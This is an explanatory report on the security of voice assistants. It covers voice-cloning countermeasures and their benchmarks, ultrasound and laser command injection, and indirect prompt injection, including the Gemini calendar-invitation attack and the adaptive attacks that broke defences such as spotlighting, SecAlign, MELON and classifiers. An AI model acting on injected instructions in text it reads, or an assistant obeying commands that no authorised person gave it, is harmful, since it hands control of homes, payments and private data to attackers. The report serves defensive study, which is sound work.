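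All these costs are minimums, because the organisers used the correct answers to choose the best threshold. A product has to set its threshold without those answers. When the organisers applied a threshold fixed in advance, the winning open-condition detector did no better than a rule that accepts or refuses every recording. Its scores apparently ran from 0 to 1 like probabilities, while the threshold was meant for a different scale. A simple conversion of the scores recovered most of the lost performance, so the fault is easy to correct once somebody notices it.

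For a home assistant, the larger gap is that ASVspoof 5 has no replay attacks. Its spoofs are synthetic or converted speech, some of it further manipulated, and the detector receives them as files. *ASVspoof 2019* (2019) covered replay as well as synthesis and conversion. The 2026 results therefore give a fair idea of how countermeasures perform on a phone line or an uploaded clip, but much less of an idea of how they perform when a cloned voice is played aloud from a phone near the assistant.

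### Asking an audio-language model to judge

Two audio-language models, which receive the voice as well as the words, did poorly without special training at a task that might otherwise need a separate detector. In *Large Audio Language Models for Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification* (July 2026), Savelyeva, Perunova and colleagues gave Qwen-Audio and SALMONN an enrolled sample and a new recording from ASVspoof 5, and asked whether the new one was the same speaker, a different speaker or a synthetic voice. Qwen-Audio was right 27.7% of the time and SALMONN 43.8%, which the researchers describe as close to chance.

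After training on about 1.8 million pairs of recordings, both models reached about 85% accuracy. SALMONN's most accurate version reached 89.3%. Its a-DCF of 0.19 was better than the 0.31 to 0.41 of three conventional combinations that the researchers rebuilt, but its equal error rate was worse, at 22% against 13% or 14%. Savelyeva and colleagues attribute this to how they had to derive a score. They used the probabilities the model gave to each answer word, but the model had not been trained to use those probabilities as a measure of confidence. The comparison with published systems is also approximate, because the researchers used a sample of 20,000 pairs and one enrolment recording where the challenge allowed three.

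In one intermediate result, adding a training objective for telling speakers apart raised SALMONN's accuracy on speaker identity from 80.5% to 95.5% but lowered its accuracy on spoofs from 96.5% to 21%. The researchers recovered most of the loss by adding a separate output for spoof detection, so each task apparently needed its own training, even within a single model.

Versions trained to explain their decisions were slightly less accurate than a version trained on the same pairs to give only the answer, and nobody has yet checked systematically whether the explanations describe what is in the recordings. An assistant may say that a voice "sounds synthetic" because that is a plausible answer rather than because it detected something in the recording, particularly if its makers have not adapted it to the task.

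### Unfamiliar generators, rooms and phone lines

Countermeasures learn from examples, and their error rates rise sharply on samples unlike those examples. After the ASVspoof 5 challenge, four of the leading open-condition teams ran their detectors on samples from other collections. Their equal error rates were 3.3% to 4.3% on ASVspoof 5 and 10% to 27% on the others, with one exception at 6.9%. Error rates were 10% to 12% even on the 2015 collection, whose generators were about a decade old, so unfamiliar material is as much of a problem as improving generators.

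Joint systems show the same drop in performance. *Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification via Wavelet Prompt Tuning and Multi-Model Ensembles* (2026) describes a cascade trained on SpoofCeleb that had an a-DCF (lower is better) of 0.04 on that collection and 0.40 on ASVspoof 5. Another entrant in the same competition, described in *Joint Optimization of ASV and CM tasks* (2026), scored 0.05 on one evaluation set and 0.22 on the final one.

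More training data helps only partly. Wang, Delgado and colleagues trained one detector on different combinations of three ASVspoof collections and tested it on 14 sets of recordings. No combination gave acceptable results on all of them. On Codecfake, a set of speech generated with neural codecs, the error rate never fell below 21%.

Telephone lines also make detection harder. A traditional line carries only the lower part of the voice's frequency range, which leaves less evidence for detectors to use. *ASASVIcomtech* (2024), which describes an ASVspoof 5 entry, reports that its system performed worse on such narrowband speech and on speech compressed by neural networks. In the recordings that Staněk and colleagues examined, all three detectors classed heavily compressed genuine speech as fake. Errors on a bad line may therefore mainly affect honest callers. A smart speaker in a kitchen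 avoids the phone network, but its microphone picks up echoes and noise from the extractor fan.

Neural codecs also make it harder to define a fake voice. They rebuild a voice with methods similar to those used in speech synthesis, so a genuine call may contain the same traces that a detector has been trained to reject. The organisers of ASVspoof 5 suggest that the definition of spoofed speech will have to change. Until it does, a detector trained to reject every rebuilt voice will also reject real people, while training it to accept rebuilt voices will remove some of the evidence it uses to identify clones.

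### Attackers who tune against both checks

A benchmark measures attacks prepared before the defenders submitted their systems. In *Practical Attacks on Voice Spoofing Countermeasures* (2021), Kassis and Hengartner of the University of Waterloo examined a more capable attacker, who has samples of the victim's voice and can build stand-in models but has no access to the target system's internals. Earlier researchers had mostly attacked the verifier or the countermeasure separately. But a change that hides traces of synthesis may make the voice sound less like the victim, so a clip that passes one check often fails the other.

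Kassis and Hengartner adjusted their clips to defeat the verifier and the countermeasure at once, and the clips still sounded like the victim. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against the most vulnerable combinations of the two, and they also demonstrated an attack over a telephone network. They deliberately produced the correlation described in the kitchen example. Multiplying the two average error rates is therefore a poor way to estimate the success of an attacker who searches for clips that defeat both checks.

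In *Breaking Security-Critical Voice Authentication* (2023), the same two researchers carried out their attack without stand-in models. They altered the cues that countermeasures generally use to recognise machine-made speech, but kept the changes small enough that the verifier still accepted the voice. Their success rate reached 99% within six attempts against the weakest systems they tested.

ASVspoof 5 then included adversarial attacks for the first time. In its open condition, the hardest of these for verification systems combined Malafide, which targets spoofing detection, with Malacopula, which targets speaker verification. The leading systems handled adversarial clips nearly as well as ordinary ones, so the weaknesses that the joint attack of 2021 exploited may well be smaller now. However, the organisers made these clips before they saw the entries, and the challenge did not let anyone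 study a finished system and try again. Its results therefore don't establish how the 2026 systems would fare against the kind of attacker that Kassis and Hengartner assumed.

### What the defenders can answer

Reported error rates for countermeasures have fallen rapidly. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a company's report on its own product, gives an equal error rate of 0.14% on ASVspoof 5 detection. It cites an academic leaderboard that lists four other commercial detectors between 0.38% and 0.79%. The winning system in the challenge itself had an error rate more than three times the highest of these. Progress on the joint task has been slower. *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) reports an a-DCF of 0.092, which would have come second in the open condition.

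These gains are real and the test is demanding, but it consists of English speech read aloud, and developers have had access to it since the challenge. Given the leading entrants' results on other collections, a buyer would learn more from one trial on fresh recordings from real homes than from a further reduction in error rate below 1% on this test.

A second reply is that a joint system can compare a recording with genuine speech from the claimed person, whereas a stand-alone countermeasure has to recognise fakes of anyone. Savelyeva and colleagues argue that this partly makes up for poor generalisation to new generators. This is plausible, because a clone from an unfamiliar generator may still get some details of the voice wrong. The help has limits, though, since the cascade whose cost rose from 0.04 to 0.40 also had enrolled speech to compare with.

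The most persuasive defence of countermeasures is that they can be useful without being reliable enough to stand alone. In the kitchen example, the countermeasure reduced the number of successful clones from 400 in 1,000 to 20 or 35, and it would still be useful if its error rate tripled in a noisy room. However, if the error rate is high, a pass should not be treated as proof that the adult is present. Kurnaz and colleagues note that some verifiers can return "no decision" when a recording is too short or too noisy. The kitchen assistant could do the same when a countermeasure score is doubtful, and ask for a PIN on the adult's phone before paying the plumber. A cold or a noisy extractor fan would then delay the payment by a few seconds instead of blocking it.

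## Commands that no authorised person addressed to the device

An assistant can act on words that weren't addressed to it, even when nobody has imitated a voice. Suppose a session is still open after the adult's last request, and she says to her partner, "We should just pay him the eighty." The verifier and the countermeasure both correctly pass the remark because the voice is hers and she is speaking live, even though she wasn't talking to the assistant.

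*Intended address* is whether the speaker meant the words for the assistant. *Channel integrity* is whether the words reached the microphone as airborne speech, since ultrasound and even light can make a microphone produce a speech signal. Neither depends on who is speaking, as a stranger may address the assistant and its owner may be talking to someone else. Wang and colleagues also list intended address separately from the source of a sound and its authority.

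### A television in the room

A wake word is a simple test of whether someone is addressing the assistant, because a person who says it presumably means to. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2017) noted in *DolphinAttack* that the Amazon Echo accepted "Alexa" from anyone who said it loudly and clearly, while Siri required "Hey Siri" in the voice of the user who had trained it. A film character who said "Alexa" could therefore start a session on an Echo of that time.

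Checking the speaker's voice does not prevent every false activation. Li and colleagues describe an episode in which people other than the phone's owner set off Siri by saying "Are you serious?" This is an anecdote about one phone, so it does not show how often such activations happen.

An accidental activation does little harm unless the assistant takes the next words as a request. Older assistants, built for narrow domains, could not interpret most television dialogue. A language model can find a plausible interpretation for far more of it, so an accidental activation may now be more likely to lead to an action.

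### Detecting speech meant for the assistant

Device-directed speech detection can use the wording, the delivery, the direction of the sound and the conversation so far to estimate whether speech is meant for the device. It can also keep running after the wake word, when the user may start talking to somebody else.

Smart glasses pick up a good deal of speech meant for other people. *WearVox* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a voice assistant can ignore it. The researchers, most of them at Meta, recorded 3,842 dialogues through the glasses' microphones, indoors and outdoors, with speakers loosely following scripts. One of the five tasks mixes 500 genuine requests with 582 pieces of *side talk*, meaning speech not directed at the assistant. The model must produce a tool call for a request and a "mute" marker for side talk. Some of the side talk comes from the wearer, so speaker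 verification alone could not solve the task.

A model that always stayed silent would score 53.8%. Kimi-Audio, an open model, scored 47.0%, GPT-4o Audio 66.0% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 88.2%. Gemini reached 91.4% when it reasoned before answering, but this added nearly 0.9 seconds of delay. These models date from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones make the same kind of mistake. In Xiong, Shen and colleagues' *MSI-Bench* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro spoke before anyone had addressed it in 21.5% of trials.

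Lin and colleagues also trained two versions of their own model. One received a single channel combined from all the microphones. The other also received the signal from one microphone, which preserved some information about where sounds came from. Accuracy rose from 85.4% to 93.9%, so the second version made fewer than half as many errors. The gain might be smaller for a kitchen speaker, because glasses are always the same distance from the wearer's mouth, whereas the adult may speak from the sink or the doorway.

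The scores are also an imperfect measure of security because they combine two errors, ignoring a request and acting on side talk, and only the second is a security problem. The proportion of wrongly accepted speech also depends on how much side talk the microphone picks up. Suppose a detector is right 94% of the time on both requests and side talk, and a microphone that needs no wake word picks up 900 remarks between people for every 100 requests. The detector accepts 94 of the requests and 54 of the remarks, so more than a third of what it accepts was not meant for the device. This is a good reason to keep the wake word, even with a detector as accurate as the best in *WearVox*.

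Even a perfect detector would not stop an attacker. Someone who wants the door unlocked will address the assistant as plainly as the owner does, and the detector would correctly classify the command as meant for the assistant.

### A second voice in the same request

The adult says, "Pay the plumber eighty pounds," and a guest adds, "No, make it a hundred." Without speaker labels, the transcript reads as if one person had corrected herself. *Still Between Us?* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) calls this a *third-party interruption* and introduces TPI-Bench, a benchmark that tests how models handle it.

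Its main test has 2,000 recordings, in which one synthetic voice interrupts another across 26 kinds of scenario. The model should take account of an interruption that helps the user, such as a correction, and ignore any other. Five existing models, including ChatGPT-4o-audio and Qwen3-Omni, did this in only 19% to 24% of cases. Unclear speech probably doesn't explain the low scores, because the researchers kept only recordings that a speech recogniser had transcribed without error.

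A second test checks whether a model detects a change of voice or relies only on the words. The transcripts of its 2,000 recordings also read like interruptions, but each recording has only one voice. Lee and colleagues first trained a model on interruptions alone. It handled 82% of the main test correctly, but it also treated 86% of the single-voice recordings as interruptions. It had apparently learned the typical wording of interruptions and made little use of the change of voice.

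Adding ordinary conversations with one user reduced that error to 67%. The researchers then added training pairs with the same words spoken by one voice or by two, so that only the sound distinguished them. The error fell to 16%, while the score on the main test stayed at 83%. On 100 real recordings from meetings, a television sitcom and the researchers' own sessions, the final model scored 60%, compared with 17% for the starting model.

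Instructions in the prompt helped much less. The untrained model's score rose only from 24% to 37% when Lee and colleagues told it that several people were in the room and whether to use or ignore the second speaker. Much of that gain came from the model ignoring the second speaker whether or not it should have. A household therefore cannot expect to fix the problem by telling its assistant to listen only to the owner.

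An assistant with a perfect score on TPI-Bench could still be unsafe to use for payments. The benchmark rewards a model for adopting a helpful correction from anybody, and a guest's "make it a hundred" may well look like one. A secure assistant also has to know whether the guest is allowed to change the amount, which the benchmark does not test.

### After the wake word

According to Zhang and colleagues, Siri in 2017 checked the speaker's voice only on "Hey Siri" and then accepted the command in any voice. If the wake phrase takes one second and the request another five, the system verifies only the first of the six seconds. The request can then come from anyone, or from a television that is louder than the user.

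A single embedding of the whole command may miss a short insertion, so the assistant could instead check each second separately. If each check wrongly rejected the adult 5% of the time and the errors were independent, the assistant would reject about 23% of her genuine five-second requests. The error rate of each check would probably be higher, because one second of speech contains less evidence than a whole sentence. It might be more practical to check separately only the words that specify the amount and the recipient, and to ask again if it is unclear who spoke them.

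### An Echo that followed its own loudspeaker

A smart speaker has a loudspeaker a few centimetres from its microphones. *Alexa versus Alexa* (Esposito, Sgandurra and Bella, 2022) showed that an Amazon Echo would carry out commands in audio it was playing itself. To play such audio, an attacker had to either get the user to open a malicious radio service on the Echo or come close enough to pair a phone with it over Bluetooth, which required no PIN.

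The attack worked because the Echo only lowered its playback volume when it detected the wake word, so the rest of the command was still audible. The researchers also found a flaw that kept the playback at full volume. With this flaw, an Echo placed among other objects carried out 99% of the commands. Ten of the 18 owners they surveyed kept theirs in such a place. In other locations, the success rate was above 50% on average.

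Using only their own accounts, Esposito and colleagues switched lights in 14 of 15 attempts, placed calls in 11 of 15 and bought something from Amazon in all five, though one purchase was the wrong item. Calls and purchases required a spoken confirmation, so the researchers had the Echo play a "Yes" a few seconds after the command. This worked because the confirmation used the same open microphone as the command.

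An attacker could also use this method to collect what users say. A malicious Alexa app started in this way could pose as Alexa and answer the user, and in trials in three households it captured all 41 things that people said to it. A spoken PIN would give little protection against this, since the false Alexa could ask for it.

People could hear the commands from up to 4.5 metres away on average, which Esposito and colleagues regarded as the main limitation. They also tried commands disguised in music, but these rarely worked through the Echo's own loudspeaker.

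The researchers reported the flaws to Amazon in January 2021. Amazon rated the report as medium severity and, in November, was working on fixes planned for December. Esposito's *Analysing and Preventing Self-Issued Voice Commands* (2023) says that Amazon had acknowledged and "(partially) fixed" the flaws. The attack experiments published in 2022 used a third-generation Echo Dot and predate Alexa+, so they do not show how vulnerable current Echos are.

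Self-issued commands, which a device plays through its own speaker, have a more specific remedy than liveness detection. The device has a copy of the audio it is playing, so it can search that audio for a wake word and ignore the same word when the microphone picks it up. Esposito argues for rejecting only self-issued commands, because some disabled people operate their assistants with synthetic voices and a detector that rejects all artificial speech would lock them out. He trained a neural network to reject self-issued commands while accepting other synthetic ones, and reports that it outperformed existing anomaly-detection methods.

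### Ultrasound and light

In *DolphinAttack*, Zhang and colleagues placed a spoken command on an ultrasonic signal, which is too high-pitched for people to hear. Microphones and their amplifiers slightly distort what they receive, and that distortion recreated the command at ordinary speech frequencies. The device filters out ultrasound only after this distortion occurs, so the filter let the command through.

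The attacker needed an ultrasonic loudspeaker near the target, but did not have to touch the device or involve its owner. Zhang and colleagues tried the method on seven speech recognition systems across 16 device models. They started a FaceTime call through Siri, put an Android phone into airplane mode and interfered with the navigation system of an Audi. Each attack they describe worked on at least one system, but not necessarily on all seven.

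*Light Commands* (2020) describes an attack that uses light instead of sound. The researchers varied the brightness of a laser beam in step with a recorded command, and the microphone converted the light into an audio signal. They injected commands into devices running Siri, Google Assistant, Alexa and Facebook's Portal from more than 100 metres away and through clear glass. They then exploited weak security in the assistants to gain access to connected locks and cars.

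A user in the room might notice the assistant's reply or its indicator light, but could not hear either kind of command. This undermines the assumption that an alert owner will catch a false command as it is given. Zhang and colleagues proposed redesigning the hardware and using software to recognise the traces left by the conversion from ultrasound. It is unclear how far manufacturers have adopted these measures or responded to the laser attack. The devices tested in 2017 and 2020 were vulnerable, but those results do not establish whether a HomePod or an Echo bought in 2026 is also vulnerable.

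### Two imaginary safeguards

No real assistant has perfect speaker verification or perfect separation of instructions from content. The first would cover every word and never accept a stranger, a recording or a clone as the claimed person. With the second, the assistant would never follow an instruction in material that it knows it is only reading or playing.

| What happens | Meant for the assistant? | Airborne speech? | Would perfect verification stop it? | Would perfect separation stop it? |
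|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film dialogue wakes the device and resembles a request | No | Yes | Yes, if the action requires an enrolled voice | Only if the device knows the sound comes from a television |
| The adult talks to her partner during an open session | No | Yes | No | No |
| A guest changes the amount in her request | Possibly | Yes | Yes | No |
| The device plays a stream containing a command | Yes, by the attacker | Yes | Yes, if the action requires an enrolled voice | Yes |
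| Ultrasound or a laser delivers a command | Yes, by the attacker | No | Yes, if the action requires an enrolled voice | No |

In this table, verification works well only for actions that the household has reserved for particular people. Anyone in the room may use the thermostat controls on Apple's HomeView, for example, so checking the speaker's identity would not stop a voice on television from changing the heating. Real products offer less protection than the table suggests. Esposito and colleagues report that Alexa did not use its voice training to lock any actions, because of known attacks on speaker verification.

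Separating instructions from other content does not stop ultrasound and laser attacks, because they arrive through the microphone, the channel from which the assistant takes its instructions. The assistant could label every email and web page correctly and still treat an injected command as a request from someone in the room. Film dialogue causes the same problem unless the assistant can recognise its source, perhaps from its direction or from a connection to the television.

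Neither safeguard helps when the adult talks to her partner, because she is an authorised user and her words do not come from a document or a recording. The assistant has to work out that she was not addressing it, or ask her before it pays.

Speaker verification and a rule against taking instructions from the device's own playback could both stop a command in a stream that the device is playing. Verification could reject the voice because it does not belong to anyone in the household, and the rule could block the command because the device is producing the audio. But if guests may switch on the kitchen light, verification would not block that command from a stranger's voice, whereas the playback rule would protect both the light and the household's bank account.

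## Instructions hidden in text the assistant reads

Suppose the adult asks the assistant to read the plumber's message and act on it, and the message also contains an instruction to unlock the front door. If the assistant obeys that instruction as though the adult had given it, the prompt injection has succeeded even though the voice checks worked correctly.

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, call this *indirect* prompt injection. In a *direct* attack, the user supplies the malicious input, and a *jailbreak* is a direct attack meant to get round the model's safety rules. The child makes a direct attack if she tells the kitchen assistant to forget the rule about sending money. She is trying to do more than she is allowed to, but the assistant at least correctly treats the words as hers. With the plumber's message, the user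 is the victim and doesn't know that anyone is giving the assistant orders.

Safety training against jailbreaks does not necessarily help with injection. It teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, but an injected instruction can ask for something users request every day, such as unlocking a door or forwarding an email. Shi and colleagues point out that even a perfectly safe model could follow an injected instruction, because the instruction looks legitimate.

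Greshake and colleagues gave the first systematic account of the problem in 2023, in *Not What You've Signed Up For*. They explained that the user can bring in the attacker's text, for instance by copying something from the internet, or the system can fetch it while carrying out a request. Voice assistants mostly face the second risk, since users speak their requests rather than paste in text.

### One sequence of tokens

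A language model receives its input as a single sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The assistant's software joins everything the model needs, including text returned by tools, into that one sequence. Shi and colleagues write the step in which an attack takes effect as

$$y=M(\text{combine}(x_{\text{user}},\,d_{\text{priv}},\,x_{\text{adv}}))$$

Here $M$ is the model, $x_{\text{user}}$ the user's request, $d_{\text{priv}}$ private information in the conversation and $x_{\text{adv}}$ the attacker's text. The output $y$ may be an answer or a tool call. All three inputs pass through "combine" before reaching the model, so the model never receives the attacker's text separately.

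The software usually adds markers showing where the user's turn ends and a tool's result begins. But the markers are tokens too, and the model has only learned from examples to treat the text after them differently, so nothing enforces the difference. A database program, by contrast, can take a command and a customer's surname in separate fields, which prevents the surname from running as a command.

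Telling the model to ignore all of the plumber's requests would not work either, because the assistant needs the amount in his message. The assistant should use the message to find the amount, but not to decide what action to take. To apply that rule, the model has to interpret the message, and a well-written injection can make it misinterpret it. Shi and colleagues found that models that follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack. They add that a weak model may resist an attack only because it cannot carry out the instruction, which does not mean it is secure.

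### A calendar invitation that opened the windows

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, used their own accounts to attack Google's Gemini on the web, on phones and in Google Assistant. The attacker needed only the victim's email address. In most of the tests, the researchers sent a calendar invitation with instructions in its title. The user's settings determine whether an invitation appears in the calendar automatically, and an invitation from someone the victim already knows is more likely to appear.

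Nothing happened until the user asked an ordinary question, such as what was on the calendar that week. Gemini then fetched the events, and the malicious title entered its input along with the others.

Google had tried to contain this kind of attack. Gemini used separate *agents* for the calendar, the home and other services, and only a central model, the *orchestrator*, could start one. But the calendar agent passed its output to the orchestrator, including the title that contained the instruction. The instruction was for the orchestrator to wait for the user's next reply. Several seconds after Gemini read the calendar, the user started a new turn by saying "thanks", and Gemini opened the windows of the flat.

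Nassi and colleagues sort 14 threats into five classes and rate the risk of each:

| Class | What the injected text takes over | Threats and ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | The current session | Abusive speech (high), spam (medium), phishing (very high) |
| Long-term memory poisoning | Later sessions, through saved information | Disinformation (low) |
| Tool misuse | The agent that fetched the text | Deleting or adding events (medium) |
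| Automatic agent invocation | Another of the assistant's agents | Opening windows (critical), turning on the boiler (high), switching lights (high) |
| Automatic app invocation | Other apps on the phone | Streaming video of the user, stealing emails, spreading a worm (all critical), stealing meeting details (very high), locating the user (high), downloading a file (medium) |

The paper describes no separate experiments for phishing, disinformation or the worm. It argues that the methods used for other threats would also work for phishing and the worm, and it cites someone else's demonstration for disinformation.

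Each rating combines the harm with a likelihood score, which is the average of six marks from 0 to 3. Most of the attacks scored 3 each for equipment (a laptop), preparation time (under a day) and opportunity (any time), and 2 each for expertise, prior knowledge and user interaction. The average is 2.5, just above the 2.4 threshold for "very likely". Nassi and colleagues report that 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk, but only 10 of the 14 threats they list, or 71%, have those ratings. They may have counted two versions of the video attack separately, since 11 of 15 would be 73%.

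The researchers reported the attacks to Google in February 2025 and published them in August. Google replied that it had added confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links, and classifiers that look for injected instructions. It said that it had rerun the original attacks and many variations against the new defences. Google called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks on working accounts. The experiments used Gemini models from early 2025, and the paper contains no independent retest of the fixes, so it does not show what a calendar invitation could do to Gemini today.

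### Listening instead of reading

Google Assistant read the abusive text aloud in one of these tests. Nassi and colleagues did not compare voice use with screen use, but people will probably notice injections less easily when listening than when reading.

A screen can show a strange event title next to the sender's name, the address behind a link, or a notice that the assistant is about to use another app. A smart speaker has to say these things aloud, and a short spoken answer will usually leave them out. The assistant also reads the plumber's words in the same voice as its own remarks. If the message contains a sentence such as "your bank needs you to confirm your details", the adult may not be able to tell whether it comes from the plumber or the assistant. Nassi and colleagues expect users to trust a link from an assistant more than one in a text message, and the same probably holds for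 spoken advice.

Long texts make this worse. At about 150 words a minute, a 900-word school newsletter takes six minutes to read aloud, so most people would ask for a summary or stop listening. The model still processes all 900 words, including any that the summary omits, and the listener can't glance back at a suspicious paragraph.

The delayed attacks on Gemini took effect when the user gave a short, habitual reply such as "thanks", "sure" or "great". Saying "thanks" was enough to turn on the boiler, although the user had not agreed to anything by saying it. A person who is typing can close the window once the answer appears, but in conversation it feels natural to reply.

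Nassi and colleagues also warn that attacks can work without the user asking anything, because some assistants process incoming messages automatically, for example to summarise notifications.

### Marking the untrusted text

The simplest defences change the prompt. *Spotlighting* scatters special markers through the retrieved text and tells the model not to trust instructions in the marked text. *Prompt sandwiching* repeats the user's request after the retrieved text, at the end of the input. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested both on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an assistant uses tools for tasks such as managing email and travel. The benchmark's ready-made attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time.

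Shi and colleagues got less encouraging results with Gemini 2.0. They generated attacks against the undefended model and then tried them on versions with a defence added. Spotlighting gave only marginal protection, as did rewording the retrieved text with another model and showing the model examples of injection in advance.

A plain warning after the retrieved text, telling the model not to reveal the user's private information, worked much better than the examples of injection, which came before the text. Shi and colleagues think the position made much of the difference. Even when they tuned their strongest attack against the warning, it succeeded in only 10.8% of conversations in a test that used calendar events to steal a passport number.

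The warning can stop the assistant from sharing private information even when the user wants it to. If the adult asks it to send her passport number to a travel agent, a model that follows the warning will refuse. The warning also wouldn't prevent an attacker from getting the front door unlocked, since unlocking a door reveals no information. Shi and colleagues suspect that the warning works better in their simple test, in which the attacker wants one extra tool call, than it would against more complicated attacks.

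### Training the model to rank its sources

*Instruction-hierarchy training*, which Wallace and colleagues proposed in 2024, teaches a model to give the maker's instructions priority over the user's, and the user's over anything in retrieved content. The training examples contain conflicts between these sources, and the model learns to follow the higher-ranked one. According to Shi and colleagues, this improved security with little loss of performance on ordinary tasks.

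Makers now defend very well against direct attacks, which come from the user. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in automated tests on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, direct attacks succeeded about 0.05% of the time. Indirect attacks, which are hidden in text the model reads, succeeded 3.77% of the time, about 75 times as often. The ratio is only a rough guide because the two tests may differ in difficulty. Still, it fits the idea that a model can more easily recognise a conflict between a user and the maker's rules than an instruction inside an email that the user has asked it to act on.

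*StruQ*, short for "structured queries", puts the request and the data in separate, marked parts of the prompt. Its developers trained a model on examples with instructions planted in the data part, so that it learned to answer only the request. *SecAlign* also trains on planted instructions, but it teaches the model to prefer a good response to each over a bad one. The developers reported that 2% of AgentDojo's ready-made attacks succeeded against Meta SecAlign, a version built for assistants that use tools.

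These methods give the model a strong tendency to treat the two parts differently, but they do not create separate fields like those in a database, because the model still processes one sequence of tokens.

### How Google trained Gemini against attacks

Google used a similar method on a larger scale for Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues generated many realistic conversations involving different tools and different kinds of private information. They then ran automated attacks against the model and collected thousands of injected texts that worked. To get correct responses, in which the model did what the user had asked and ignored the injection, they added the warning described above and discarded every case in which the model still obeyed the attacker. They then trained the model on the correct responses without the warning, so that it would behave as if the warning were there.

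To test the result, they attacked Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 with three methods, always trying to steal a passport number. In TAP, an attacking language model repeatedly rewrites its text based on earlier attempts. Actor-critic is similar but also uses information about how close each attempt came to succeeding. Beam search adds strings of near-random tokens. The table gives the success rate of the best text each method found, measured on conversations the attacker had not used in the search.

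| Tool | Attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Actor-critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | Beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | Actor-critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar | Beam search | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues report an average reduction of about 47%, which is the mean of the six differences in percentage points. Most of that comes from beam search, whose strings look nothing like normal writing. Against TAP, which writes fluent English, the rate for the calendar tool hardly changed. The training data had included the email tool but not the calendar tool, so the protection evidently carried over only partly to a new tool.

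These rates are for the model alone, whereas Google's products add further safeguards. Together, the training and the warning reduced the calendar rate under TAP to 6.2%, compared with 10.8% for the warning on Gemini 2.0. Shi and colleagues also report that the training did not noticeably harm the model's general performance, which had been a common worry about this method.

In one test, 92% of 1,799 prompts containing attacks tuned against Gemini 2.0 worked on that model, but only 18% worked on Gemini 2.5. A developer who relied on this test alone would have concluded that the new model was far safer than it was.

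### Detectors beside the model

A *content classifier* is a separate, usually smaller model that examines retrieved text and flags suspected injections before the assistant acts on them. It plays much the same role for text as a spoofing countermeasure does for voice. Meta combines a classifier called PromptGuard 2 with an auditor that checks whether the assistant's actions still fit its task. According to VentureBeat, the pair cut the success rate of AgentDojo attacks from 17.6% to 1.75%.

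Other detectors examine the response. Shi and colleagues tested one that judges whether the model's response makes sense for the user's request. It doesn't receive the retrieved text, so the attacker's words never reach it directly. All four detectors they tried gave middling results. One of them flagged statistically unlikely text, and they set it so that it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless content. The best attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time.

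A false alarm rate of 1% can also mean that most alarms are false when attacks are rare. Suppose the household's assistant reads 10,000 messages, events and web pages a year, and 10 of them contain an injection. The detector wrongly flags about 100 harmless items and catches at most 10 attacks, so at least ten alarms in eleven are false. If the assistant interrupts the adult for each one, she will soon learn to dismiss them.

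### Attackers who adapt

Most of the low figures above come from *static* tests, in which the attacks are fixed before anyone chooses the defence. An *adaptive* attacker studies the defence and keeps changing the attack until it works. Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used adaptive attacks against 12 published defences. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks, and the rest were meant to stop prompt injection.

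Their automated attacks all follow the same loop. A program proposes texts, tries them on the defended system, scores the results, and starts the next round from the best texts. In one version, the program is a language model that learns from its scores by reinforcement learning. In another, a language model rewrites the best earlier attempts.

The attacks' success rate rose from as low as 1% to more than 95% against spotlighting and prompt sandwiching. Many of the texts presented the attacker's task as a step the assistant had to complete before it could finish the user's task. Repeating the user's request doesn't help against that, because the model treats the attacker's task as part of that request. The success rate against Meta SecAlign rose from 2% to 96%. StruQ failed in every case tested, usually because the attacker's text imitated system instructions. The StruQ test was easy for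 the attacker, who only had to make the model print a particular phrase.

Content classifiers did little better. The attacks got past three of them, including PromptGuard, more than 90% of the time, and past a fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. In these tests the attacker could see the classifier's confidence score, which a real attacker might not. The successful texts often looked like routine office notices, and a classifier strict enough to block them would also have blocked a lot of legitimate mail.

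MELON, another defence, runs the assistant a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the same tool call appears again, it must have come from the text the assistant read, so MELON blocks it. Attackers who knew nothing about MELON succeeded 76% of the time. Those who knew how it worked wrote instructions that took effect only in the first run, and succeeded 95% of the time.

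Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants typed their attacks into a web form without knowing which defences they faced, yet together they beat every challenge. On a subset where the researchers compared people with the automated search, people succeeded in every case and the search in 69%.

These results also cast doubt on part of *Invitation Is All You Need!* Nassi and colleagues estimated that five further protections would reduce every risk to medium or lower, assuming an attacker would then need a cluster of graphics processors, doctoral-level expertise, inside knowledge and months of preparation. Those assumptions lower the likelihood score to 1.17, just under the limit of 1.2 for "unlikely". One more point on any of the six marks would raise it to 1.33, and the critical threats would return to a high risk. The competition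 suggests that a patient attacker with a web browser can sometimes succeed without the cluster or the inside knowledge. However, it did not test the same five protections, and some of them, such as asking the user to confirm, operate outside the model.

Nasr and colleagues tested whether a defence can be broken, and did not study how much effort it takes. They assumed an attacker with large computing resources and many attempts. A burglar targeting one house would have neither 500 helpers nor a copy of the assistant to practise on. But the effort may be small. Shi and colleagues spent less than $10 producing a highly successful attack against the undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash, and an attacker can send a working text to any number of people.

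### Injection rates in 2026

The newest models resist injection much better than those of 2025. In July 2026, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Opus 5, a document on the model's capabilities and safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) followed in September. Both include results on attacks collected by Gray Swan, a security company that runs public competitions in attacking AI models. Anthropic's card also covers adaptive attacks.

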